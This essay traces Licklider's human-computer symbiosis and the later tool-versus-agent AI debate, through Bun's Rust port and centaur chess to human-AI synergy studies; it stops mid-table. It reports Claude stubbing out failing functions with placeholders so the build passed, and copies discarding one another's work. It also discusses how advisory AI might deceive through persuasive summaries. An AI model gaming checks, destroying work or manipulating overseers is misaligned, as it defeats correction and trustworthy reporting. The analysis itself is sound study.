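# Augmentation or autonomy: J. C. R. Licklider's distinction and its return in AI alignment debates

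## What did Licklider and the AI pioneers propose, and how deep was the split?

People who build computers for intellectual work have long had two aims. One is intelligence augmentation, in which computers extend what people can do while people still direct the work. The other is autonomous AI, a system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person deciding each one. J. C. R. Licklider drew an early version of the distinction in a 1960 paper, which described a close partnership between people and computers and predicted that machines alone would eventually outperform this partnership. Later writers turned the distinction into a story about two rival camps. A similar choice has since come up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers there argue over whether a powerful system can remain a tool and how much of their own thinking they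 can hand over to one.

Licklider (1915–1990) was an American experimental psychologist who came to computers from research on hearing and on radar displays. From 1962 to 1964 he was the first director of the computing office at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which had the largest computer research budget of any federal agency, according to the historian Chigusa Kita's *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (2003).

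### A partnership for the interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree needs one particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped human brains and computers would be coupled that closely, and he placed this arrangement between what J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man" and artificial intelligence. In the first, the operator supplies all the initiative and judgement, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In the second, the machine does the thinking by itself.

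Licklider had a low opinion of existing systems that combined people and computers. Their designers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and kept people on to do what the machine could not, so the operators were there "more to help than to be helped". He had in mind SAGE, the computer network that directed American air defence. In a 1958 talk to the Air Force, which Kita found among Licklider's papers, he complained that SAGE was too much a matter of men aiding the machine.

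In the symbiosis Licklider proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations, which together can be too probable to neglect. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other clerical work that fills the time between decisions. Where the statistics allowed, it would evaluate proposed actions in an elementary way. It would also do some pattern recognition, though Licklider expected people to be clearly better at it.

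Licklider wanted to bring the computer in before anyone had fully stated the problem. A user who could think the whole problem through beforehand would not need symbiosis. In 1960, a program halted if it met a case its author had not foreseen. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way, who would formulate the problem today, spend tomorrow with a programmer, and wait until next week for 47 seconds of calculation. The commander would then receive twenty feet of printed numbers suggesting a tactic to look into.

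Licklider's evidence for this division of labour was a record of his own work. In 1957 he looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, found none, and spent the spring and summer tracking his own working hours. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. No two experimenters had measured the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours converting figures before he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

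The study is thin, since Licklider was its only subject, gave up on detailed records when keeping them became his main activity, and admitted that the sample was inadequate. It makes a decent case that a machine could take over a great deal of the work in a data-heavy science, but gives no reason why the other 15 per cent should stay with people.

Licklider did not think people would keep the leading role in thinking for ever. Herbert Gelernter's program at IBM already proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar errors, and Licklider thought it best to avoid a quarrel with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence" by conceding them the distant future. By writing "(other)", he counted himself among the enthusiasts. Before then he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances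 together. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone could not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He also qualified his claim that people would set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

The 1980 figure was not independent of Licklider's own opinion, since he had himself given the Air Force an estimate of 10 to 20 years in November 1958, speaking for one of the study's committees. Kita reads the phrase "man-computer symbiosis" as a protest against full automation, which seems right as a comment on the systems of the late 1950s. But the same papers show that Licklider was also competing for money. The Air Force was weighing three research programmes (artificial intelligence, bionics and symbiosis), and in 1961 he presented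 his own as the most practical while recommending that it fund artificial intelligence as well. He disputed the automators' timetable, but he did not argue in the 1960 paper that people ought to keep setting the goals once machines think better than they do.

### Engelbart's larger system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, was more stubborn about augmentation. He told Adams and Lowood, in *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 2* (1987), that he had left his own start-up in the 1950s because running it left no time for the idea. He said someone at SRI then advised him to keep quiet about it if he wanted to be hired. By 1962 SRI and the Air Force were paying him to write it up.

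In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) set out to improve the whole system of a person, language, artifacts, methods of work, and the training to use them. An educated adult's ability to solve hard problems already depends on writing, arithmetic, filing cabinets and habits learned at school, and a computer is one more artifact in that system. The parts depend on one another, so a laboratory that improved only the hardware would miss most of the gain. For example, if a machine lets a writer move paragraphs easily, the time saved matters less than the new ways of drafting that become worth learning, which the writer then has to learn.

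*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), the version published a year later, defined success as a person being able to approach a complex situation, understand it well enough for the purpose at hand, and find solutions. Understanding the situation faster or better counted as augmentation. Engelbart's strategy was bootstrapping, in which the researchers would be the first users of their own tools and methods and would use each improved one to make the next. The Engelbart Institute still puts bootstrapping at the centre of *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*.

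Licklider divided tasks between two unlike partners, while Engelbart started from a person who changes along with the tools. This contrast is only partial, since Licklider told Aspray and Norberg in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988) that he too had wanted systems that would improve the user as well as the computer. They differ more clearly on time, because Licklider's interim period of partnership depends on how long people stay ahead of machines and Engelbart's definition of success does not.

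### What McCarthy and Minsky wanted

John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky wanted the machine itself to be intelligent. McCarthy was the main organiser of the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. He wrote the proposal with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, and it started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Two years later he and Minsky ran into Jerome Wiesner in a hallway at MIT and asked him for an artificial intelligence laboratory. McCarthy recalled in Aspray's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989) that they wanted a room, a keypunch and two programmers, and that Wiesner also gave them six graduate students.

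After moving to Stanford in 1962, McCarthy worked on robots and on programs meant to reason in formal logic. He was reacting against the pattern recognition of the 1950s, which produced only a yes or a no, whereas a robot that has to pick up an object needs a description of how it is laid out. In his first robotics proposal, he promised that within a couple of years a machine would assemble a Heathkit, a build-it-yourself electronics set. A person would write the machine's program, but nobody would share the thinking while it worked.

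Licklider remembered the difference similarly, telling Aspray and Norberg that Minsky and McCarthy tended to see interaction with computers as a convenience for writing AI programs, whereas he expected a considerable period in which working with the computer would be "of the essence". So both sides wanted a screen and a keyboard, but they disagreed about what these were for and how long people would need them. They also drew on the same results. Gelernter's geometry program, Licklider's best illustration of where machines were heading, began as a suggestion of Minsky's at Dartmouth, and McCarthy advised IBM on building it.

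### Two laboratories, or one community?

In *The Transhuman Condition*, an extract from his book *Machines of Loving Grace*, the journalist John Markoff (2015) described two rival engineering communities, one automating human activity and the other assisting it. He argued that designers now face an ethical choice between designing people into their systems and designing them out. He also reported some contempt between the communities. When Engelbart demonstrated his project at MIT, Minsky complained that he was wasting research money on a glorified word processor. *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024) tells the story in its simplest form, with two laboratories on either side of Stanford University, McCarthy's trying to replace the human mind and Engelbart's trying to extend it.

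Others place the quarrel at MIT. In *No need to fear the rise of the machines*, a column for *The Times*, Ridley (2018) put McCarthy and Minsky on one side and Licklider and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on the other. He agreed with the biographer Walter Isaacson that augmentation had won.

The MIT version holds up poorly. In a 1996 passage that Markoff quotes in *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, McCarthy did say that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape cybernetics, whose focus on analog feedback he thought misguided, and partly to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. But that dispute was about method and temperament, and Licklider got on with both men. He was a faithful member of Wiener's weekly discussion circle, and he brought in Minsky and McCarthy as consultants at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the Cambridge firm where he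 worked from 1957. Minsky had been a student in Licklider's Harvard seminar and, as Kita notes, later listed him as a mentor.

The Stanford version has more to it, but the technology, the money and the people all complicate it.

Symbiosis needed time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once by dividing its time among them. Computers in 1960 were too fast and too costly to sit idle while one person thought, and Licklider's paper put this problem first among the obstacles. McCarthy did as much as anyone to solve it. He circulated a memo on time-sharing at MIT and supervised the programming of BBN's system, and Licklider thought he was probably the source of most of the motivation for time-sharing. The head of MIT's computing centre once asked McCarthy whether he wanted to work on time-sharing or artificial intelligence. McCarthy chose artificial intelligence, but he was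 soon chairing the committee that pressed for time-sharing.

The Pentagon funded both laboratories, and many of the payments came from Licklider's own office. He recalled having a budget of about 14 million dollars when he arrived at ARPA in October 1962. Kita found that, of the first nine organisations Licklider funded, eight had some connection with time-sharing and four received money for artificial intelligence: Allen Newell's group at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, McCarthy's at Stanford, Minsky's at MIT, and the System Development Corporation (SDC), a contractor in Santa Monica. Engelbart's employer, SRI, was also among the nine. When MIT proposed its large computing programme, Project MAC, Licklider insisted that it include artificial intelligence.

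Licklider was still not neutral. Kita argues that he backed artificial intelligence because it might improve communication between people and machines, which his own plan depended on. McCarthy found him reluctant at first because the two had been too close at BBN, but got a small contract.

Engelbart had a bad start, though one would expect him to gain most from a friend in Washington. He had asked for a local computer and an interactive workstation, but Licklider told him to connect a display to SDC's time-shared machine in Santa Monica, several hundred miles away. Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive, while Licklider recalled that ARPA had funded him "pretty well". Both can be true. In that first year, time-sharing, which McCarthy had promoted, held back augmentation more than any rival laboratory did.

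People also moved between the camps. Bill Duvall was a programmer on Shakey, a wheeled robot that SRI designed to plan its own actions. He moved to Engelbart's group, also at SRI, and in October 1969 he made the first connection over the network that became the internet. Terry Winograd worked on conversational programs at MIT in the 1960s. He left the field after seminars in the 1980s with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, and later steered a student named Larry Page towards web search. Edward Feigenbaum went the other way. According to Aspray's *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), ARPA recruited him in 1964 for time-sharing at Berkeley, and a year later he was doing artificial intelligence at Stanford with ARPA's money.

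Markoff is right that there was a line to cross, as his stories of Duvall and Winograd show. But both men crossed it because of doubts about feasibility, which lose their force as machines improve. Duvall found that the robot did not work very well, and Winograd came to believe that intelligent machines had real limits. Ivan Sutherland, whom Licklider picked as his successor at ARPA, recognized this problem in the 1960s. People were talking about a semi-automated laboratory in which a mathematician proves theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland argued that the laboratory would be useless if a machine could prove new theorems by itself. He expected interest in such partnerships to give way, in the distant future, to interest in computers that sense and act on the world directly.

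Markoff's later remarks make the split look less sharp. In Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), he maintained that the two research communities do not really speak to each other, but he guessed that half of the AI field wanted to keep people in the loop, and he named well-known AI researchers who regard Engelbart as their hero. By 2024 he thought the two approaches might be merging. He also conceded that augmentation can replace workers, since fewer may be needed if each is more capable. Publishers Weekly's review of *Machines of Loving Grace* fairly called the book "conflicted", though the history is mixed on the same points. The two camps did have different aims, but in the 1960s there was little separation between their people, budgets or buildings.

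### Four questions in one

The choice between augmentation and autonomy involves several questions, and the founders' answers do not divide neatly into two positions.

The two camps of the 1960s hardly differed in practice on who would set the goals, whatever they expected to happen later. Licklider had people set the goals, at least at first. McCarthy's robot would also have got its goal from a person, who wanted a Heathkit assembled.

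Licklider was less protective of human control over carrying out actions than his reputation suggests. He observed that we give people goals but give computers courses, spelling out each step. He wanted to give computers goals too, and one of the two routes he described was a program that devises its own procedure for reaching a stated goal. His founding paper on symbiosis therefore contains an early version of the idea of autonomous AI. The later proposal for tool AI, which works out and displays options but leaves every action to a person, is stricter than anything he asked for.

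A person can set the goal, take every action, and still lose control of the thinking in between. The preferences of whoever picks the precedents, frames the comparison and suggests the next step steer that thinking. Licklider expected the contributions of the person and the computer to blend until they were hard to separate. In his example, both find precedents relevant to a decision, and the computer then suggests a course that agrees with the person's intuition. He presented this as a success. It did not trouble him that the person might be unable to tell afterwards whose judgement had prevailed, perhaps because the computers he knew had no significant preferences.

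The last question is whether the human improves the result. Licklider predicted that the partnership would perform intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone. It is a stronger claim that the partnership would also outperform the machine alone, and his interim lasts only as long as that claim holds. Chess players later tested the stronger claim with centaurs, teams of one person and one machine. The log Licklider kept in 1957 could not settle either comparison, because it recorded how one man spent his days before the partnership existed.

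## Can powerful AI stay a tool, or does usefulness make it an agent?

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, would not recommend SI, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of AI more intelligent than people. One of his complaints was that SI assumed such a system would be an agent with a goal, and so concentrated on finding a safe goal. Karnofsky thought there was a safer design, and that programmers would probably arrive at it anyway.

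### Display or execute

Karnofsky described two programs that both calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data. A tool AI then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A and the other actions that score well, while an agent AI carries A out.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change some settings and get another. The program gains nothing if the driver follows the route, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it, or a far more capable program built the same way, to trick anyone.

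Karnofsky claimed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be much less dangerous in tool mode than in agent mode. He also forecast that tool mode "ought to be our default picture" of AGI, because nearly all existing software could run that way. The safety claim could be true even if the forecast failed. Tool mode resembles the arrangement Licklider wanted for his interim period, but Karnofsky based his picture on the software of his own day.

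Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of SI, disputed both claims in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He countered the forecast by pointing out that most software acts without first showing anyone a suggestion. For example, a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds. People overestimate how often software consults them because those are the cases they see. He added that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to McCarthy or Minsky either.

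He disputed the safety claim, arguing that the display step is hard. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search through billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can check unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could insist on explanations that people understand, but the program would then be optimising its output for its effect on a human mind, which is dangerous.

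Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents* (2012). A harmful plan from a very intelligent system would be a list of steps, such as running an algorithm, funding a laboratory and emailing a politician, with no label marking it as harmful. People would have to judge the plan by its summary, which might leave out the one effect that mattered. If the designers counted a summary as good whenever people in the future agreed that it was, a plan to lobotomise everyone, described as a cure for everyone, could score very well. Armstrong concluded that a tool was slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

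Much of this disagreement depends on what the score measures. A program could rank plans by the amount of P to expect if people carry the plan out, E[P | people carry out A]. A seductive summary doesn't raise a plan's score on that measure. Or it could rank them by the amount of P to expect once it has displayed the plan, E[P | the program displays A]. Persuasion does raise this score, since a plan that nobody adopts achieves nothing. Armstrong's argument that a tool would favour plans people never want to stop depends on the second measure. The engineer Eric Drexler later argued for the first in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He held that a system can optimise its advice without optimising people's acceptance of it, though he warned that competition might still favour appealing messages. The first measure removes the incentive to deceive, but a program can still omit a harm from its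 summary because nobody told it that the harm was important.

### The price of keeping a person in the loop

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. His first argument is economic. People would rather be driven to their destination than given excellent directions, so a firm that lets its software act will outcompete one that makes it wait for approval. Gwern allowed that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but he expected the competitive pressure to persist.

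Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a number on the waiting. Let a job take one unit of time, of which a person accounts for the share h and the machine for the rest, 1 − h. If the machine becomes k times faster and the person does not, the job now takes h + (1 − h)/k, so

speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

However large k becomes, the speedup stays below 1/h.

| Human share of the time (h) | Machine 10 times faster | Machine 100 times faster | Ceiling |
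|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Gwern's example was a trading system in which human oversight takes half the time, so speeding up the machine alone can at most double the system's speed. The temptation to remove the overseer also grows as the machine improves. Once the machine is ten times faster, removing the human step makes the whole job another 11 times faster. Once the machine is a hundred times faster, removing that step makes the job another 101 times faster.

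The formula counts only the time a machine spends waiting, so someone who watches while the machine works and steps in occasionally may slow it very little. The formula also leaves out errors. Gwern thought people would eventually add more mistakes than they caught, as happened in centaur chess, but his discussion of trading shows the danger of removing people. Few people supervise a fast trading program, so when one fails, as at Knight Capital, losses can mount before anyone understands the fault.

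His second and more original argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent as well as faster. A system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Similarly, a neural network can focus on the informative parts of its input, spend more computation on hard questions, pick its own training examples and run experiments to fill the gaps in its knowledge.

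Several of these choices are compatible with tool AI as Karnofsky defined it. A network that gives more weight to one word of a sentence than another is not acting on the world, and a route planner could do the same and still leave the driving to a person. Experiments and data collection are harder to reconcile with his definition. Karnofsky answered that a tool could propose the data it needed, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once these had proved safe. This procedure is sensible, but the tool becomes slightly more of an agent with each review that people drop.

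Gwern also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose only to communicate. The tool's options are therefore a subset of the agent's, so the agent's best option is at least as good as the tool's, and better when acting helps.

The proof is valid for the best possible agent, but training may not produce that agent. Gwern himself states that the proof assumes enough data for the system to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for exploration to pay off. Even then, it shows only that the agent is "at least as good" as a tool, so its advantage could be large or zero. The proof also concerns performance on whatever the training measures. If that measure is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, the agent's extra options include ways to score highly while doing harm. The proof therefore supports the forecast that agents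 will outcompete tools, but it does not show whether they are safe.

### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's 2019 report rejected the assumption, shared by most of Karnofsky's critics, that very capable AI would be a single mind. He expected general intelligence to come from a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A translation service could surpass every human translator without doing anything but translate. Agents would be one kind of service among others, and the collection as a whole would not need a single goal.

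Drexler argued that AI technology could improve itself at an accelerating rate without a self-improving agent. Theorists of runaway AI had usually imagined such an agent, a system that rewrites its own code, becomes more intelligent, and repeats the process. Drexler pointed out that AI research is a set of tasks, such as design, training, testing and upgrades. Services can take these over one by one, and each round produces better services for the next. In reply to the speed argument, he said that people could guide and monitor this research from outside its fast inner loop, so they would seldom slow it down.

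Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, responded in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

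Many tasks are hard to divide between separate services. To write his reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he could not see how to split that work between an understanding service and a writing service. If many services need the same abilities, merging them is more efficient. It would also be more efficient to remove people who no longer contribute, such as a chief executive who cannot improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it. The merged system might then be given an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this outcome would be dangerous.

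Language models soon strengthened the case for merging. Many readers had taken the report to predict that each task would have its own model, trained from scratch. Within a few years, developers were training one large foundation model and adapting it cheaply to thousands of tasks. General ability therefore arrived early, in single systems built by a handful of companies. A flaw in one foundation model could also affect every service built on it.

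In 2023 Drexler defended his AI services model but conceded that language models had diverged far from what he expected and made general agents easier to build than he had thought. He argued that a general model can still fill narrow roles, so a company can build a system from separate translators, critics and planners even if they all run on the same network. He knew of no persuasive argument that one unified agent would be more valuable. In response, a reader suggested that an agent that can earn money unsupervised is worth a great deal to its owner, even if it adds nothing to the economy as a whole that services could not.

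Drexler's defence explains how engineers can organise AI, but it is a weaker safety argument than the original. Separate roles give less protection when the same model fills all of them, because a critic that shares the planner's blind spots will miss the planner's mistakes.

### A predictor that nobody rewards for consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed recent proposal for non-agentic AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another answers questions with probabilities. They wanted scientists to use it for research, including research on how to build more intelligent systems safely. They also wanted it to serve as a guardrail on other companies'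 agents, estimating the probability of harm before an agent acted and blocking the action if the risk was too high. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has also argued for building powerful tools instead of autonomous general AI.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: the actions open to a system, how far it pursues goals, and its intelligence. They want to limit the first two while increasing the third. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* welcomes the division but objects that enough intelligence could trivially lead to the other two.

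Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has since tried to show why a powerful AI might stay a tool. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) attributes this mainly to two features of the training. The system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it treats human goals in its training text as facts to explain rather than goals to adopt. The training also never rewards it for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. Armstrong and Drexler were divided over the same issue, whether a system gains by persuading people, and LawZero settles it in the training rather than relying on how someone words the question.

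LawZero also published a mathematical argument that this training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero assumes that such patterns are rare among the networks that training starts from and that nothing in the training favours them. These assumptions still need experimental tests. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated accidental errors, or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

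The last exclusion is the most important, because Bengio now intends to build such an agent. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in April 2026, he acknowledged the demand for agents. He plans to ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and to derive a policy for acting from the answers. He believes the same kind of mathematics can guarantee the agent's safety, though in July LawZero still described agentic versions as current research.

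If a programmer can separate calculation from execution, as in Karnofsky's two instruction sets, another can rejoin them with a few lines of code. A program that grades chess moves is a tool until someone makes it play the highest-graded move. An honest predictor would still be a gain, since an agent that relies on it would at least start from truthful estimates. But its builders cannot ensure that it remains a tool, because whoever deploys it decides that.

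### What users chose

Early language models seemed to support Karnofsky's view, since they produced text and left people to act on it. By April 2023, one commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited him with foreseeing them but thought Gwern was winning in the end, because people were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Software engineering has since gone furthest in that direction.

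*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large example. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimated that rewriting the 535,496 lines of Zig would take three engineers who knew the code well about a year. He did it in 11 days with Anthropic's model Claude.

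He spent about three hours with Claude working out how Zig patterns should map to Rust, then tried the method on three files before extending it to all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file. At least two others, shown only the changes and told to assume the code was wrong, looked for bugs, and another fixed them. Up to 64 copies ran at once. They worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failures in Bun's test suite, while Sumner watched the output and rewrote the instructions when something went wrong. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The port introduced 19 known regressions, which the team fixed.

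A strict tool could not have done this. The change added about a million lines, and a person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 35 days just to read it. Sumner estimates that the port was about 33 times faster than human work. Under Amdahl's law, a speedup that large is possible only if the steps that had to wait for a person took no more than 3 per cent of the original year.

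Sumner still set the goal, chose the method and decided when to merge. The machines carried out the work themselves, as Gwern had predicted, and they were organised largely as Drexler had pictured, with narrow roles, critics separate from authors, and a person monitoring from outside the loop.

The case is limited evidence about the market. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, and the one-year estimate is his. Bun also had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language, so machines could do most of the verification. Few jobs outside software have anything similar. But the move toward agents is hard to dispute when even Bengio, the leading advocate of the alternative, is now designing one, and Karnofsky's forecast was wrong.

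The success of agents does not refute his separate claim about safety. He had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and argued that doing so would ignore ordinary caution and that security measures were needed to stop them.

Later systems do weaken one premise of the claim. His dangerous agent maximised a single quantity, whereas language models usually interpret a request with common sense, as another commenter on the 2023 post observed. But when Sumner asked for all of Bun's components to compile, Claude replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Earlier, about two minutes into the full run, several copies of Claude had begun issuing commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work. A person approving each command would probably have stopped this, but the run would have lost most of its speed.

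Sumner could easily correct these mistakes by changing the instructions and running the job again. Rerunning a job can't undo the release of a pathogen or the start of a war, so waiting for human approval before an agent takes actions that could have such results may be worth far more than the time lost. The value of that approval would still depend on the quality of the summary the person reads.

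## Do people and machines together still beat machines alone?

A person who approves an AI's actions may prevent a disaster without being better at the job than the AI. Whether the person also improves the work is a separate question, and chess players have been testing it since 1998.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a format he called advanced chess, in which each player used a PC running a chess program of his choice. The programs caught tactical blunders, so the players could concentrate on strategy. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the draw to the machine cancelling his advantage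 in calculation. No program played by itself, so the match could not show whether a player with a program was stronger than a program alone.

In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter, with any mix of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. They knew less about chess than the grandmasters they faced and had less computing power than some other entrants, but they were very good at getting their computers to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with a computer could outweigh both a stronger player and a stronger machine.

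One tournament is weak evidence for such a rule, and an entry that used Hydra won the next event in the series. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan analyzed all eight events, held from 2005 to 2008. He used Stockfish 4, a program from 2013, to grade 850 performances from these tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often, 85 came from the freestyle events. The freestyle entrants' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. But the computers that did best on that measure had played with more thinking time, so the teams were probably stronger than it suggests.

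### When the human stopped helping

Accounts of when the human contribution ran out differ by more than a decade, mostly because they concern games of different lengths.

Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, Chow (2010) replied to a discussion of Kasparov's essay by pointing out that the famous tournament took place two years before Rybka, a much stronger program, won the world computer championship. He thought the amount a person could contribute "keeps shrinking".

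The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess in a book as a model for future work. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he reported that the best teams of people and programs still beat programs alone at 90 minutes a game in about 2008, but perhaps no longer did. His evidence was a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, and he wanted more systematic tests. He explained that the human player could cut off unpromising lines of search, manage the clock, set traps in openings the opposing program was known to use, and notice where two programs disagreed and have both analyze the position again. Cowen expected this last skill to survive longest, but as programs approach perfect play, their disagreements lie deeper and it becomes harder to know which to trust.

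In games of an hour or two, the human advantage probably disappeared between 2008 and 2013. The result of a 2017 freestyle chess tournament fits that estimate, since a program playing alone finished first and the best centaur, a human playing with a program's help, came third.

The advantage of people and machines together lasted longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs. Jon Edwards, a world correspondence champion, describes how this changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with a new move he had prepared before the game. Programs had overlooked the move because it seems to lose a piece when they search only a few moves ahead. After programs based on neural networks arrived, Edwards won his world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins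 came from a clerical error. Strong correspondence events now regularly end with every game drawn.

All these draws make the human contribution hard to measure. A person may still find slightly better moves than the program, but the result won't show it if the game is a draw.

### Three stages, and where software stands

*Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post from the ACS research group, generalises from cases like chess to a model with three stages. Each field of work may pass through them at its own pace:

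- **Human period:** people clearly outperform AI.
- **Cyborg period:** people and AI have different strengths, and a team beats either alone.
- **AI period:** the team does about as well as the AI alone, and the person's contribution is negligible or negative.

In 2023 the post placed alignment research in the human period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess and go in the AI period. The cyborg period resembles the interim partnership Licklider described, though the post does not cite him. This period could be short, and some fields might skip it or never leave it. But the post treats it as pivotal, because teams of people and machines would be more powerful than people had ever been and would probably make the main decisions about deploying advanced AI.

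Readers disputed the chess example. One argued that a team cannot be weaker than its program, because the person can always play the program's move. This is true only if the person knows when to do so. If human advice is worse than the program's in 999 cases out of 1,000 and nobody can pick out the exception, following it makes the team weaker. In another comment, a reader proposed a more practical test, under which a field has reached the AI period once moving the last dollar of a fixed budget from computing to human labour makes the result worse.

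In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared software engineering to chess. He said the field was in a "centaur phase" that might be "very brief", which Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* took to mean perhaps only a few years. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports that he placed the same phase in chess 15 to 20 years earlier, which fits the evidence from the shorter games fairly well.

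Amodei was making a forecast, and his company sells the agents that would end the phase. The chess analogy is also incomplete, because the rules of chess define winning, while someone has to decide what a piece of software should do. Sumner did this when he had Claude rewrite Bun. People could keep that role long after they stop improving the code. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* was unsure whether a field where people only supply preferences and feedback belongs in the second stage or the third.

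### What the experiments found

Experiments outside chess measure how much better a person does with AI than without it. They also measure synergy, which means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. If performance is all that matters, only synergy is a reason to keep both the person and the AI.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these predate generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI in October 2026, using an almost entirely new set of studies.

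Both reviews express results as Hedges' g, which puts different kinds of score on a common scale:

g = J × (team's mean score − comparison's mean score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the mean. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. A g of 0.53 means the average team scored about half a standard deviation above the average person working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 70 per cent of those people.

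| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments in 74 papers | 420 papers |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
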